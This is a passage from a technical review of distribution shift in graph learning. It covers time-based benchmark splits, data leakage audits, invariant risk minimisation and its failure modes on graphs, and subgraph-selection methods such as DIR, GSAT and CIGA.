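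Ten of the tasks come with dates, and for these the benchmark has three settings. The first splits the nodes at random, with 50% for training, 25% for validation and 25% for testing. The second keeps these proportions but uses the oldest nodes for training and the newest for testing. In both, the model has the whole graph during training, except for the labels of the validation and test nodes. The third setting uses the same split by time but removes the later nodes and their edges from the training graph, as in a real network, where future nodes do not exist yet.

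The next table compares GAT with LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted decision trees, which are popular in industry. These models add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. LightGBM cannot process a graph, so the researchers gave it each node's features and the mean, maximum and minimum of its neighbours' features. The "constant" columns give the best score possible when every node gets the same prediction. All scores are multiplied by 100, and dashes mark runs that exceeded 24 hours.

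| Task | Metric | GAT: random | GAT: time | GAT: later nodes hidden | Trees: random | Trees: time | Trees: later nodes hidden | Constant: random | Constant: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&M product category | accuracy | 79.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 | 67.1 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| Home region of Pokec users | accuracy | 46.7 | 20.4 | 13.4 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Website topic | accuracy | 50.5 | 39.2 | 38.8 | – | – | – | 28.4 | 23.3 |
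| Banned crowdworkers | average precision | 63.8 | 38.6 | 24.5 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 45.5 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Creators of explicit art | average precision | 50.6 | 41.9 | 41.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| Fraudulent websites | average precision | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.0 | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| H&M product price | $R^2$ | 81.7 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 0.0 | −2.9 |
| Clicks on advertisements | $R^2$ | 35.7 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 35.4 | 38.7 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
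| Views of Twitch users | $R^2$ | 76.1 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 43.6 | 24.8 | 0.0 | −22.3 |
| Views of art creators | $R^2$ | 59.0 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.0 | −9.3 |

GAT scores lower under the time split on nine of the ten tasks, all except advertisement clicks, with a median loss of about ten points. Hiding the later nodes lowers the score by a further 14 points for banned crowdworkers and seven for Pokec, a social network, but by less than a point for website topics and for both tasks about art creators.

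Some of these losses have little to do with what the network learned. Average precision measures how high a model ranks the positive examples, and a constant or random ranking scores about the share of positives in the data. Among the crowdworkers that share fell from 22% to 9%, so GAT's score would have dropped even if it had separated the two classes equally well. One correction is to rescale the score so that 0 is a ranking without information and 1 a perfect ranking, as *Empty scaffold allocation bias in molecular distribution shift evaluation* does for its molecules. With positive share $q$ and average precision $AP$, this is

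$$\frac{AP-q}{1-q}$$

GAT's result for crowdworkers then falls from 0.54 to 0.33, which is still a large loss. Whether GAT does worse on fraudulent websites depends on the metric. Its rescaled score falls from 0.20 to 0.16, but its average precision rises from 31 to 110 times the share of positives. For H&M product categories, the constant model scores the same under both splits, so GAT's loss of 18 points is unambiguous.

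The regression tasks have a similar complication. A model that always predicts the average of the test labels gets an $R^2$ of zero, but the constant model scores −22.3 on Twitch views because the average in the training data is far from the average among later users.

The trees compete well with GNNs even though they cannot process edges. In a separate comparison with random splits and only 10% of the nodes for training, trees with neighbour features had the best result on four of the 14 tasks. Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova attribute this to the way trees handle numerical features, since a plain neural network with the same neighbour features did worse than the GNNs on those tasks. Most of the trees' success still depends on the graph. On Pokec, under the random split with more training data, LightGBM's accuracy is 5.1% without neighbour features and 12.2% with them, compared with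 46.7% for GAT. The trees are not reliably more robust either. They match GAT on H&M prices under the time split but lose far more than GAT on Twitch.

The time split changes the models' scores much more than their order. The models compared are LightGBM, with and without neighbour features, and four GNN architectures. On nine of the ten tasks, the model with the highest average under the random split was also the best, or within a point of the best, in both time settings. The exception is again the crowdworker task, where GAT leads under the random split, GCN under the time split and LightGBM once the later nodes are hidden. The GNNs' results on this task vary widely from run to run, with standard deviations of eight to ten points in the last setting, so the order among them is uncertain. A company that used a random split to choose between these models would usually have picked the best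 one or one close to it, but it would have expected much better performance than it got.

Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025) cover a broader range of problems in *GraphBench*, whose 38 datasets include social networks, circuit and chip design, combinatorial optimisation and weather forecasting. They criticise the social networks in GraphLand for relying largely on static, undirected friendships and a limited set of profile features. Their social dataset comes from Bluesky, a platform for short public posts. The dataset has separate directed graphs for quotes, replies and reposts, and represents users by the content of their posts. The task is to predict the median number of likes, replies and reposts that a user's future posts receive.

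Even a split by time involves choices about how much the graph changes. Stoll and colleagues build the training graph from interactions in the period of the first 55% of posts, and the test graph from those in the period of the first 85%. The test graph is therefore denser, which can affect a GNN that sums the vectors of each node's neighbours. They kept all past interactions to avoid losing information about users who have been inactive lately. Keeping only the most recent interactions, which they leave for future work, would probably have made the shift in density smaller.

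Models predict poorly on Bluesky. On the graph of quotes, the best GNN has a mean absolute error of 0.734, compared with 0.784 for a network that ignores the edges. The best $R^2$ for likes is 0.17. Edges help more with ranking users. The rank correlation between predicted and actual replies is 0.36 for the GIN variant and 0.18 without edges. These scores all come from the time split, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty is due to the shift and how much to the unpredictability of social media.

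GraphBench also tests networks on larger problems than those they were trained on. In tasks where an exact procedure defines the right answer, such as algorithmic ones, the same rule applies at every size, so a drop in performance cannot come from a change in the relation between input and label. That explanation can rarely be ruled out with data about people. Shifts in size are also realistic, because an engineer may well want to train a network on small problems, which take little compute to solve, and use it on large ones.

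### Errors in the underlying data

A realistic split is of limited use if the records are wrong. *Auditing widely used biomolecular benchmarks reveals systematic data inconsistencies* (Schuh, Daniluk and Sieber, 2026) examined 51 benchmark configurations used in drug discovery, some of which are different splits of the same data. It checked for molecules that occur in both the training and the test data (leakage), and for identical molecules with contradictory labels. The vast majority of datasets had some leakage, but the rates were low, with a maximum of 4.95% in a dataset on how quickly liver cells clear a drug. The highest rate of severe label conflicts was 0.74%, in ClinTox, a dataset on toxicity in clinical trials.

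The researchers tested the effect of such errors by adding more of them. Copying every test molecule into the training data raised ROC-AUC by 0.18 on average, and adding a contradictory copy of every training molecule lowered it by 0.32. These amounts are extreme, so the results show the direction of the effect but not its size in the published benchmarks.

A second experiment is more relevant to rankings. On 28 datasets, Schuh and colleagues trained six models on molecular fingerprints, which are lists of a molecule's small substructures. They then kept the predictions fixed and changed only which test molecules they scored. In the original test sets, 31.5% of molecules shared a scaffold with a training molecule, 7.1% were close relatives of one, 1.3% were exact copies of one, and 0.9% had duplicate or conflicting labels. The remaining 59.2% had none of these problems.

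When only problem-free molecules were scored, the original winner still came first on 23 of the 28 datasets, so most wins did not depend on leaked test molecules. Rankings were less stable when the selection contained more copies and close relatives, but random selections of the same size were also unstable, so small test sets explain part of this. Conflicting labels had the clearest effect. In 12 of the 14 datasets that had enough of them to test, adding more to the selection reduced the original winner's chance of coming first to below one half. The average rank correlation with the original order (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.33, so about ten of the 15 pairs among the six models kept their order.

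The audit thus casts doubt on claims that one model is slightly better than another on these datasets. It does not overturn any ranking of GNNs or of methods for OOD generalisation, because the experiment included neither. The experiment also did not include DrugOOD or any node-prediction dataset, but it did cover the HIV data that GOOD also uses. Copies of a molecule have the same scaffold, so GOOD's covariate split by scaffold should not put them in both the training set and the OOD test set. It can still put them in both the training set and the ID test set, which would raise the ID score and make the drop to the OOD score look slightly larger than it is. A concept split selects molecules one at a time, so copies can also be in both the training and OOD test sets.

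Changes to the data also cause small differences. *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting* (2026) examined the top models on the leaderboards of Therapeutics Data Commons, the source of 22 of the 51 configurations. Even perfectly described models did not reproduce their published scores exactly, probably because the platform does not number its versions or list its changes, so a later user may be testing on different data.

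### Isolating a cause or matching use

Controlled splits are better for finding out why a network fails. In the GOOD-Motif split by base, only the base is meant to change, so a network that does badly on unfamiliar bases must have been affected by that change. By contrast, when GAT loses 26 points on Pokec, the cause could be the users' profiles, their friendships, the mix of regions or all three. But the size of the drop in a controlled split depends on how different the researchers made the training and test data, so it is a poor guide to the drop a user will see in practice.

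Natural data also allow some control. GraphLand's three settings change one thing at a time, first the age of the test nodes and then the visibility of later nodes, and the constant model gives a rough check on whether the labels have shifted. The resampling technique of Schuh and colleagues could add further control. If researchers selected later crowdworkers for scoring so that 22% of them were banned, as in the random split, the share of positives could not explain any remaining loss in performance. The main weakness of a time split would remain, since it covers a single stretch of history. Retraining with new random seeds measures how much results vary between trained networks, but not how much they vary from year to year.

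Realism also depends on what a user knows about the new data. GeSS, a benchmark with data from particle physics, materials science and biochemistry, tests methods at three levels of access to the test domain: no data, inputs without labels, and inputs with a few labels. For example, a physicist who trained a model on simulations may have plenty of unlabelled detector data, while a company predicting how next year's customers will behave has none.

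GraphLand and the Bluesky experiments compare architectures and simple baselines, all with ordinary training. They are good evidence that time splits are hard and, in GraphLand's case, of how much such a split can lower accuracy. Neither tests whether training methods designed for distribution shift would reduce that drop.

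## How does training for invariance work, and why can it fail on connected nodes?

Ordinary training pools its data and ignores which environment each example came from. Invariant learning uses that information to find relations that hold in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% of those in another. In the pooled photographs, grass is a good sign of a cow. Comparing the countries shows that the link between grass and cows varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same.

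### Three ways to use environments

Finding the features that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for, on which one classifier is best in every environment, means solving one optimisation problem inside another. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole network and $R^e$ is its average loss in environment $e$. IRMv1 multiplies the network's output by a dummy weight $w$, which stays at 1. The gradient measures how much the loss in one environment would change if the output were scaled up or down a little. A network that relies on grass should be more confident in the country where 90% of cows stand on it and less confident in the other, so its gradients can't be zero in both. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gradient penalty relative to the ordinary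 loss. IRMv1 remains in use, for example for text classification in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026).

Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) compares the losses themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, add the variance of the losses across environments, multiplied by a setting $\beta$:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[R^e(\Phi)\big]$$

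Training for invariance uses equal losses as a means of finding invariant features, whereas fairness research treats equal losses for different groups of people as a goal in itself.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) has no penalty and minimises the loss in the worst training environment, $\max_e R^e(\Phi)$.

The following made-up example compares two networks for the motif problem, one that relies on the base and one that relies on the motif. "Slope" is the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty, and lower totals are better.

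| | Loss in environment 1 | Loss in environment 2 | Slopes | ERM (sum) | GroupDRO (maximum) | VREx ($\beta=100$) | IRMv1 ($\lambda=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the base | 0.10 | 0.24 | −0.2 and 0.2 | **0.34** | **0.24** | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| Relies on the motif | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.50** | **0.50** |

ERM and GroupDRO select the network that uses the base, and VREx and IRMv1 select the one that uses the motif. The base network's losses in the two training environments are 0.10 and 0.24, which sum to 0.34. Their variance is 0.0049, and VREx multiplies it by 100, which adds a penalty of 0.49. The motif network has a higher loss in both training environments, but its loss doesn't depend on the environment.

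The drawback can be worth accepting because a test environment may lie far outside the range of the training environments. In GOOD-Motif, the error of a network that relies on the base grows by one percentage point for each point that the pairing rate drops, from between 1% and 5% in the training environments to 67% in the test set. GroupDRO only guards against mixtures of the training environments, in which this network's error never exceeds 5%. If the losses are equal in all training environments, by contrast, extrapolating the trend gives the same loss in the test environment.

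Krueger and colleagues tested this on coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. The best possible accuracy was 75%. ERM scored 17.1%, GroupDRO 22.3%, IRM 66.9% and VREx 68.7%, though some of these scores come from settings tuned on the test set. On Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of the task, with settings chosen using only the training domains, VREx scored 52.1%, level with ERM and IRM.

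### When the penalties mislead

Equal losses are the wrong goal if some environments are harder to predict than others. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ a consequence of it:

$$X_1\sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y=X_1+N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2=Y+N(0,1)$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Using $X_1$ as the prediction of $Y$ gives mean squared errors of 10 and 20. Using $X_2$ gives an error of 1 in both, so ERM, GroupDRO and VREx all favour $X_2$, although a test environment could change $X_2$ arbitrarily. Only two linear predictors, $X_1$ and the constant zero, have no IRMv1 penalty in either environment. $X_1$ has the lower loss, so IRMv1 selects it if $\lambda$ is large enough. Krueger and colleagues confirm that VREx does poorly when the noise in the label differs between environments.

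Krueger and colleagues do not expect IRM to improve on ERM under pure covariate shift, because any network that has learned the relation between the complete input and the label is then already invariant. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), citing *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2020), states that IRMv1 is guaranteed to find the invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than spurious features. GOOD-Motif has three training environments under concept shift, which would be enough for at most two spurious features.

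All three methods can also fail because training uses losses on samples, whereas the theory concerns expected losses over whole distributions, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out. A large network can bring the sample losses close to zero in every environment, which leaves almost no difference in loss to equalise. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues showed this for GroupDRO in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), using photographs of celebrities in which few blond people were men. ERM and GroupDRO both fitted the training images almost perfectly, and each classified only 41.1% of test images correctly in its worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented the perfect fit, GroupDRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. The groups were combinations of label and sex, so the researchers had to know the spurious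 feature in advance.

### Aligning features

Another family of methods tries to give the network's internal features the same distribution in every environment. Deep CORAL, introduced by Sun and Saenko (2016) in *Deep CORAL*, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2$$

$C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of two sets of data, $d$ is the number of features, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The original method compares training data with unlabelled test data, but the same loss can compare two training environments. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) notes that a network can minimise this loss alone by mapping every input to a single point, so it needs to be combined with the ordinary loss. *Unsupervised domain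 adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) still uses it in this form.

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) contains a second network trained to predict which environment an example came from, using the features produced by the main network. The main network is trained to produce features that prevent the second network from predicting this accurately.

Both approaches can remove useful information. In the example above, $X_1$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so a network that matches feature distributions can't use it as it is. Changes in the share of each class cause a similar problem. Suppose 22% of crowdworkers broke the rules in one environment and 9% in another. A network with perfectly aligned features has to flag the same share in both. If it flags 22%, it wrongly flags at least 13% of the workers in the second environment.

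### Why neighbours complicate matters

IRMv1 and VREx were not designed for connected data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, argue that message passing gives both methods an additional way to fail. In their data model, every node has an invariant feature $X_1$ and a spurious feature $X_2$, and in environment $e$

$$Y^e=(\tilde A^e)^k X_1+n_1,\qquad X_2^e=(\tilde A^e)^m Y^e+n_2+\epsilon^e$$

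Multiplying by $\tilde A^e$, a rescaled adjacency matrix, replaces each node's value with a weighted combination of its own value and those of its neighbours. A node's label therefore depends on the invariant features of nodes up to $k$ steps away. The spurious feature depends on the labels of nodes up to $m$ steps away, much as the citation index depended on a paper's sub-area in the earlier example. The terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise, and $\epsilon^e$ is a disturbance that differs between environments.

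The GNN in this model processes the two features separately, then adds the results, weighted by $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Weights in its lower layers determine how many rounds of averaging each feature goes through. The invariant solution is $\theta_1=1$, $\theta_2=0$ and $k$ rounds of averaging for $X_1$.

Without a graph, the model reduces to $Y=X_1+n_1$ and $X_2=Y+n_2+\epsilon^e$. Wang and colleagues prove that IRMv1 and VREx both learn to ignore $X_2$ in this case, because setting $\theta_2$ to zero removes $\epsilon^e$, the only thing that makes the environments differ.

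On a graph, the environments can also differ in their edges. Suppose the network averages $X_1$ over $s$ rounds and ignores $X_2$. The IRMv1 penalty is then zero only if, in every environment,

$$\theta_1^2\,\big\|(\tilde A^e)^sX_1\big\|^2=\theta_1\,\big\langle(\tilde A^e)^kX_1,\,(\tilde A^e)^sX_1\big\rangle$$

Apart from $\theta_1=0$, the only solution is

$$\theta_1=\frac{\big\langle(\tilde A^e)^kX_1,\,(\tilde A^e)^sX_1\big\rangle}{\big\|(\tilde A^e)^sX_1\big\|^2}$$

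If $s=k$, this ratio is 1 everywhere. If not, it depends on the edges.

For example, suppose the true depth is $k=2$ and each node's invariant feature is either positive or negative, with the same size throughout an environment. In environment 1, every node has three neighbours, two with its own sign and one with the opposite sign. Averaging over a node and its neighbours gives $(1+1+1-1)/4$, or half the original value. In environment 2, every node has nine neighbours, eight with its own sign and one with the opposite sign, so averaging gives $(9-1)/10$, or 0.8 of the original value.

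| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | ±16 | ±6.25 |
| After one round | ±8 | ±5 |
| After two rounds (the label, without noise) | ±4 | ±4 |
| Weight needed after one round | 4/8 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Weight needed after two rounds | 1 | 1 |

A network that averages only once needs a weight of 0.5 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. No single non-zero weight fits both, and with a weight of zero the network predicts zero for every node. Ignoring the spurious feature therefore no longer removes the penalty. Using that feature, $X_2$, can lower the ordinary loss because it contains information about the label that a network of the wrong depth misses.

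### What the theorem establishes

Wang and colleagues prove that under this data model the IRMv1 and VREx objectives have more than one solution, and that some solutions use the spurious feature. In the proof, a "solution" is a point where the gradients are zero, so training could stop there, but the theorem doesn't show that it usually does. In the example, a network that averages twice and ignores $X_2$ still has no IRMv1 penalty.

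The argument is strongest for a GCN, whose number of layers fixes the depth in advance. If that number is wrong, the network can't reach the invariant solution. Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to networks that can learn their depth, such as GAT, but this part of the proof has a gap. They argue that once the gradients for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are zero, those for the lower-layer weights are zero too, so nothing moves the network towards the right depth. That would require the output to respond to the lower-layer weights in the same way in every environment, which it doesn't in the example. If the network starts to give neighbours some weight in a second round, the signal changes in proportion to 0.25 of its size in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2. The gradient for the depth can then be non-zero even where the gradient for $\theta_1$ is zero.

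The VREx half is also inconsistent, because $\theta_2=0$ is among the solutions in the formal theorem but invalid according to the last line of its proof.

The model is also simple, with no non-linear functions, only two features per node and a numerical label. Wang and colleagues defend the linear network by citing work in which linear GNNs perform about as well as non-linear ones. They also assume that the causal pattern, the part of the neighbourhood that determines the label, is stable across environments for every class. This assumption matters most for the method they propose instead.

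### Aligning nodes of the same class

Cross-environment intra-class alignment (CIA) adds a penalty on the distance between the representations of two nodes that have the same label but come from different environments:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CIA}}=\mathbb E_{e\neq e'}\ \mathbb E_{c}\ \mathbb E_{i,j}\,\big\|\phi(i)-\phi(j)\big\|$$

Here $c$ is a class, $i$ and $j$ are nodes of that class in environments $e$ and $e'$, and $\phi$ gives a node's representation. In the example, two positive nodes from different environments have values of 8 and 5 after one round of averaging, but both have 4 after two. The penalty is therefore smaller at the right depth. It also discourages the use of $X_2$, which contains the disturbance $\epsilon^e$. Wang and colleagues prove that CIA finds the invariant solution in their model. Because CIA compares nodes within a class, it also avoids the problem that Deep CORAL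 and DANN have when class proportions change. CIA resembles MatchDG, an earlier method for images.

The proof assumes the stable causal pattern, which holds in the example only because the larger features in environment 1 exactly offset the weaker averaging there. With features of ±16 in both environments, the values after two rounds would be 4 and 10.24, and CIA would penalise the correct solution. Real graphs may well violate the assumption, for instance if papers in one field start citing other fields more often.

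Too much alignment also removes useful differences between nodes. On an artificial four-class dataset, the accuracy of CIA with a heavy penalty fell to 25% (chance level) after about 50 passes through the data.

CIA needs to know the environment of each node, and most node datasets do not record it. Some methods try to infer the environments, but Wang and colleagues' second method, CIA-LRA (localised reweighting alignment), does without them. It aligns nodes of the same class that lie within a few steps of each other, and gives each pair a weight proportional to

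$$\frac{r^{\text{diff}}_{ij}}{d(i,j)\,r^{\text{same}}_{ij}}$$

In this formula, $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between the nodes, $r^{\text{same}}$ is the difference in their shares of same-class neighbours, and $r^{\text{diff}}$ is the sum of the differences in their shares of each of the other classes. Suppose two nodes of class A are three steps apart. The first node's neighbours are 60% A and 40% B, and the second's are 50% A and 50% C. Then $r^{\text{same}}$ is 0.1, $r^{\text{diff}}$ is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the weight before normalisation is 3. If the second node's neighbours were 30% A and 70% B instead, both differences would be 0.3 and the weight would be 1/3.

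CIA-LRA is based on the idea that same-class neighbours mostly contribute invariant features and other neighbours mostly spurious ones, so the best pairs of nodes to align differ only in their spurious features. Wang and colleagues support this with correlations on the citation network Cora. However, they measured the invariant features using a network trained with VREx, and their own theorem implies that such a network may rely on spurious features. CIA-LRA also learns a mask that reduces the influence of some edges.

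### Accuracy on GOOD

The table gives average OOD accuracy on GOOD's splits of Arxiv, Cora, WebKB and the artificial dataset CBAS, with six splits for each kind of shift. Wang and colleagues trained each network three times and selected models on OOD validation data.

| Method | GAT: covariate | GAT: concept | GCN: covariate | GCN: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.74 | 59.57 | 57.52 | 60.75 |
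| IRM | 57.59 | 59.46 | 57.12 | 60.84 |
| VREx | 58.46 | 59.83 | 57.62 | 60.98 |
| GroupDRO | 58.09 | 59.70 | 57.31 | 61.02 |
| Deep CORAL | 58.08 | 60.69 | 56.81 | 60.79 |
| CIA | 59.68 | 60.89 | 58.38 | 61.83 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.94 | 63.03 | 59.79 | 65.31 |

The scores on GOOD do not show that averaging over neighbours makes IRM and VREx fail. Both methods barely differ from ERM there, as the theorem would lead us to expect, but VREx is also within a point of ERM on three standard image benchmarks in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which involve no message passing. The GOOD scores could also have other causes, since IRM isn't expected to help under pure covariate shift and the training environments in the concept splits are deliberately similar.

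With GAT under covariate shift, CIA-LRA beats ERM by an average of 4.2 points, but about two thirds of that comes from CBAS (10.0 points) and WebKB (7.1 points). WebKB is tiny, and ERM's standard deviation there is 6.1 points. The gains are 2.7 and 4.8 points on the two Cora splits, and about 0.3 points on each split of the much larger Arxiv. On the Arxiv degree split under covariate shift, CIA-LRA took 1,248 seconds to reach its best test accuracy, compared with 74 for ERM. CIA-LRA also had more settings to tune than IRM or VREx.

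A more direct test replaced VREx with CIA inside EERM, a method by Wu, Yan and colleagues that generates artificial environments. On Cora split by degree, accuracy averaged over both kinds of shift rose from 47.3% to 57.3%, which suggests that VREx was reducing EERM's accuracy. However, plain ERM averages 58.3% on the same two splits.

Depth does seem to affect accuracy in practice, though choosing it may not require a new objective. Wang and colleagues trained GCNs with ERM on Cora with a covariate shift in node degree, and accuracy was 55.8% with three layers and 59.0% with one. CIA-LRA reached 58.4% with three layers.

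## How do methods find the part of a graph that determines the label?

IRM, VREx and the alignment methods change the loss but still let the network use any part of its input. When the task is to predict a property of a whole graph, the causal picture suggests a more direct approach, which is to find the part $C$ that determines the label and predict from $C$ alone. Four methods from 2022 and 2023, DIR, GSAT, CIGA and LECI, do this with a shared pipeline but differ in the training signal that separates $C$ from the rest of the graph.

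### The shared pipeline

A GNN computes a vector $z_i$ for each node and turns the vectors at the two ends of each edge into a score between 0 and 1. The scores divide the graph $G$ into an estimated invariant subgraph $\hat G_C$ and a remainder $\hat G_S$. A second GNN then predicts the label from $\hat G_C$, except in GSAT, which reuses the first GNN.

The network has to learn the scores from the labels of whole graphs. Chen and colleagues write the aim as

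$$\max\ I(\hat G_C;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat G_C\perp E$$

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$, and it is zero if the two are independent. The condition on the right requires $\hat G_C$ to be independent of the environment. Ordinary training achieves the first half, since a low prediction loss requires a subgraph with information about the label. It does not enforce the independence condition, because the base also contains information about the label. Wu and colleagues tested four networks that select nodes or edges by attention or pooling and train with the ordinary loss. On the most biased version of their motif problem, these networks scored between 31.8% and 33.6%, no better than guessing.

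### DIR: swapping the remainders

Discovering invariant rationales (DIR), the method that Wu and colleagues propose, scores each edge by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z_i^\top z_j)$, where the sigmoid maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The edges with the highest scores, a fixed share $r$ of the total, form $\hat G_C$. DIR then pairs each $\hat G_C$ with remainders from other training graphs and keeps the label of the graph that $\hat G_C$ came from. All pairs with the same remainder $s$ form an artificial environment with average loss $R_s$, and the objective is

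$$\min\ \mathbb E_s[R_s]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s[R_s]$$

This is the penalty of VREx on environments that DIR makes itself, so it needs no environment labels.

DIR combines scores from the two pieces rather than joining the pieces into new graphs. It uses one classifier for $\hat G_C$ and another for the remainder, and multiplies the first classifier's scores by the sigmoid of the second's. Suppose the first classifier gives a house graph a score of 2 for "house" and 0 for the other two classes. If the remainder is a wheel, which usually accompanies houses in training, the sigmoid for "house" might be 0.9. The combined score is then 1.8, which gives a probability of 75% and a loss of 0.29. If the remainder is a tree, the sigmoid might be 0.2, which gives a probability of 43% and a loss of 0.85. Combinations that contradict the shortcut therefore have more influence on training. After training,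 DIR drops the second classifier and predicts from $\hat G_C$ alone.

Wu and colleagues prove that the true $C$ satisfies their principle, and that the solution is unique if only one subset of the graph qualifies as $C$. But DIR swaps whatever the network has placed in the remainder, whether or not the split is correct. If $\hat G_C$ is the base, the swaps shuffle the motifs and a prediction that relies on the base alone does not change, so the variance is zero, as it is for the correct split. Only the average loss then favours the motif, and in GOOD-Motif predictions from the motif and from the base differ by three errors in a hundred graphs.

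### GSAT: a price on information

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, describe a method that uses noise instead of swaps. Graph stochastic attention (GSAT) treats the score $p_{uv}$ of an edge as a probability and keeps the edge with that probability in each training pass. Its objective is

$$\min\ -\mathbb E\big[\log P(Y\mid\hat G_C)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{(u,v)}p_{uv}\ln\frac{p_{uv}}{r}+(1-p_{uv})\ln\frac{1-p_{uv}}{1-r}\Big]$$

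The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probabilities are from a default $r$, usually 0.7. Before multiplying by $\beta$, this penalty is 0 for an edge with $p_{uv}=0.7$, 0.36 for an edge that is always present and 1.20 for one that is always absent. Training therefore raises a probability to 1 only where always including the edge reduces the prediction loss enough to offset the penalty. An edge that doesn't help stays near 0.7, so GSAT makes the base unreliable without removing it.

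The KL term is an upper bound on $I(\hat G_C;G)$, the amount of information that the subgraph retains about the graph. In theory, then, GSAT maximises

$$I(\hat G_C;Y)-\beta\,I(\hat G_C;G)$$

If we count only the types of motif and base in the motif problem with a pairing rate of 97%, the motif has 1.58 bits of information about the label, the base 1.36 and the whole graph 1.58. The motif or the base alone retains 1.58 bits of information about the graph, and both together retain 1.81. With $\beta=0.5$, the objective is highest for the motif, at 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the whole graph and 0.57 for the base.

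Miao and colleagues prove this in general for $\beta$ between 0 and 1, provided that $Y=f(C)+\varepsilon$, where $f$ is invertible and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of the graph. Both conditions are restrictive. If $f$ is invertible, the label determines the subgraph, apart from noise, so each class can have only one pattern. The researchers' own chemical example breaks this condition, because they name –OH and –NH₂ as groups that make a molecule soluble, and the label "soluble" does not determine which of them is present. The noise condition rules out one of the two causal cases that Chen and colleagues distinguish.

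### Fully and partially informative motifs

In the first case, the invariant features are *fully informative*, meaning that the label is independent of $S$ given $C$, as in the motif problem. In the second, they are only *partially informative*, because the label is noisy and $S$ depends on the label, as the citation index does in the earlier example.

The motif problem becomes the second case if some graphs have the wrong label and the base follows the label as recorded. The table compares three versions. Its last two columns show how often two graphs with the same label also have the same motif and how often they have the same base.

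| Version | Motif matches label | Base matches label | Bits about label: motif | Bits about label: base | Pairs with same motif | Pairs with same base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 100% | 97% | 1.58 | 1.36 | 100% | 94% |
| Partially informative, few errors | 95% | 90% | 1.25 | 1.02 | 90% | 82% |
| Partially informative, many errors | 80% | 90% | 0.66 | 1.02 | 66% | 82% |

With few label errors, GSAT's theoretical objective favours the motif if $\beta$ is above about 0.22. Below that, keeping both the motif and the base scores higher, because together they provide 1.41 bits of information about the label. With many errors, the best subgraph includes the base for any $\beta$. DIR has the same difficulty. A predictor that uses the base is wrong on 10% of the training graphs, compared with 20% for one that uses the motif, and swapping changes neither error rate. Once the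 pairing disappears at test time, the predictor that uses the base is right on only a third of the graphs, while the one that uses the motif is still right on 80%.

A method designed for features that are only partially informative about the label can also fail when they are fully informative. For example, a network might use both motif and base and classify every training graph correctly. Its loss is then zero in every environment, so the IRM and VREx penalties are also zero, yet the network may fail when a path replaces the bases seen in training. According to Chen and colleagues, IRM handles only partially informative features, an earlier information-bottleneck method for subgraphs handles only fully informative ones, and DIR has no guarantee for either.

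### CIGA: agreement within a class

Chen and colleagues designed causality-inspired invariant graph learning (CIGA) to cover both cases without environment labels. Graphs of the same class from different environments should have the same motif but often different bases. CIGA therefore looks for subgraphs that agree within a class. Its first version is

$$\max\ I(\hat G_C;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat G_C\in\arg\max_{|\hat G_C|\le s_C} I(\hat G_C;\tilde G_C\mid Y)$$

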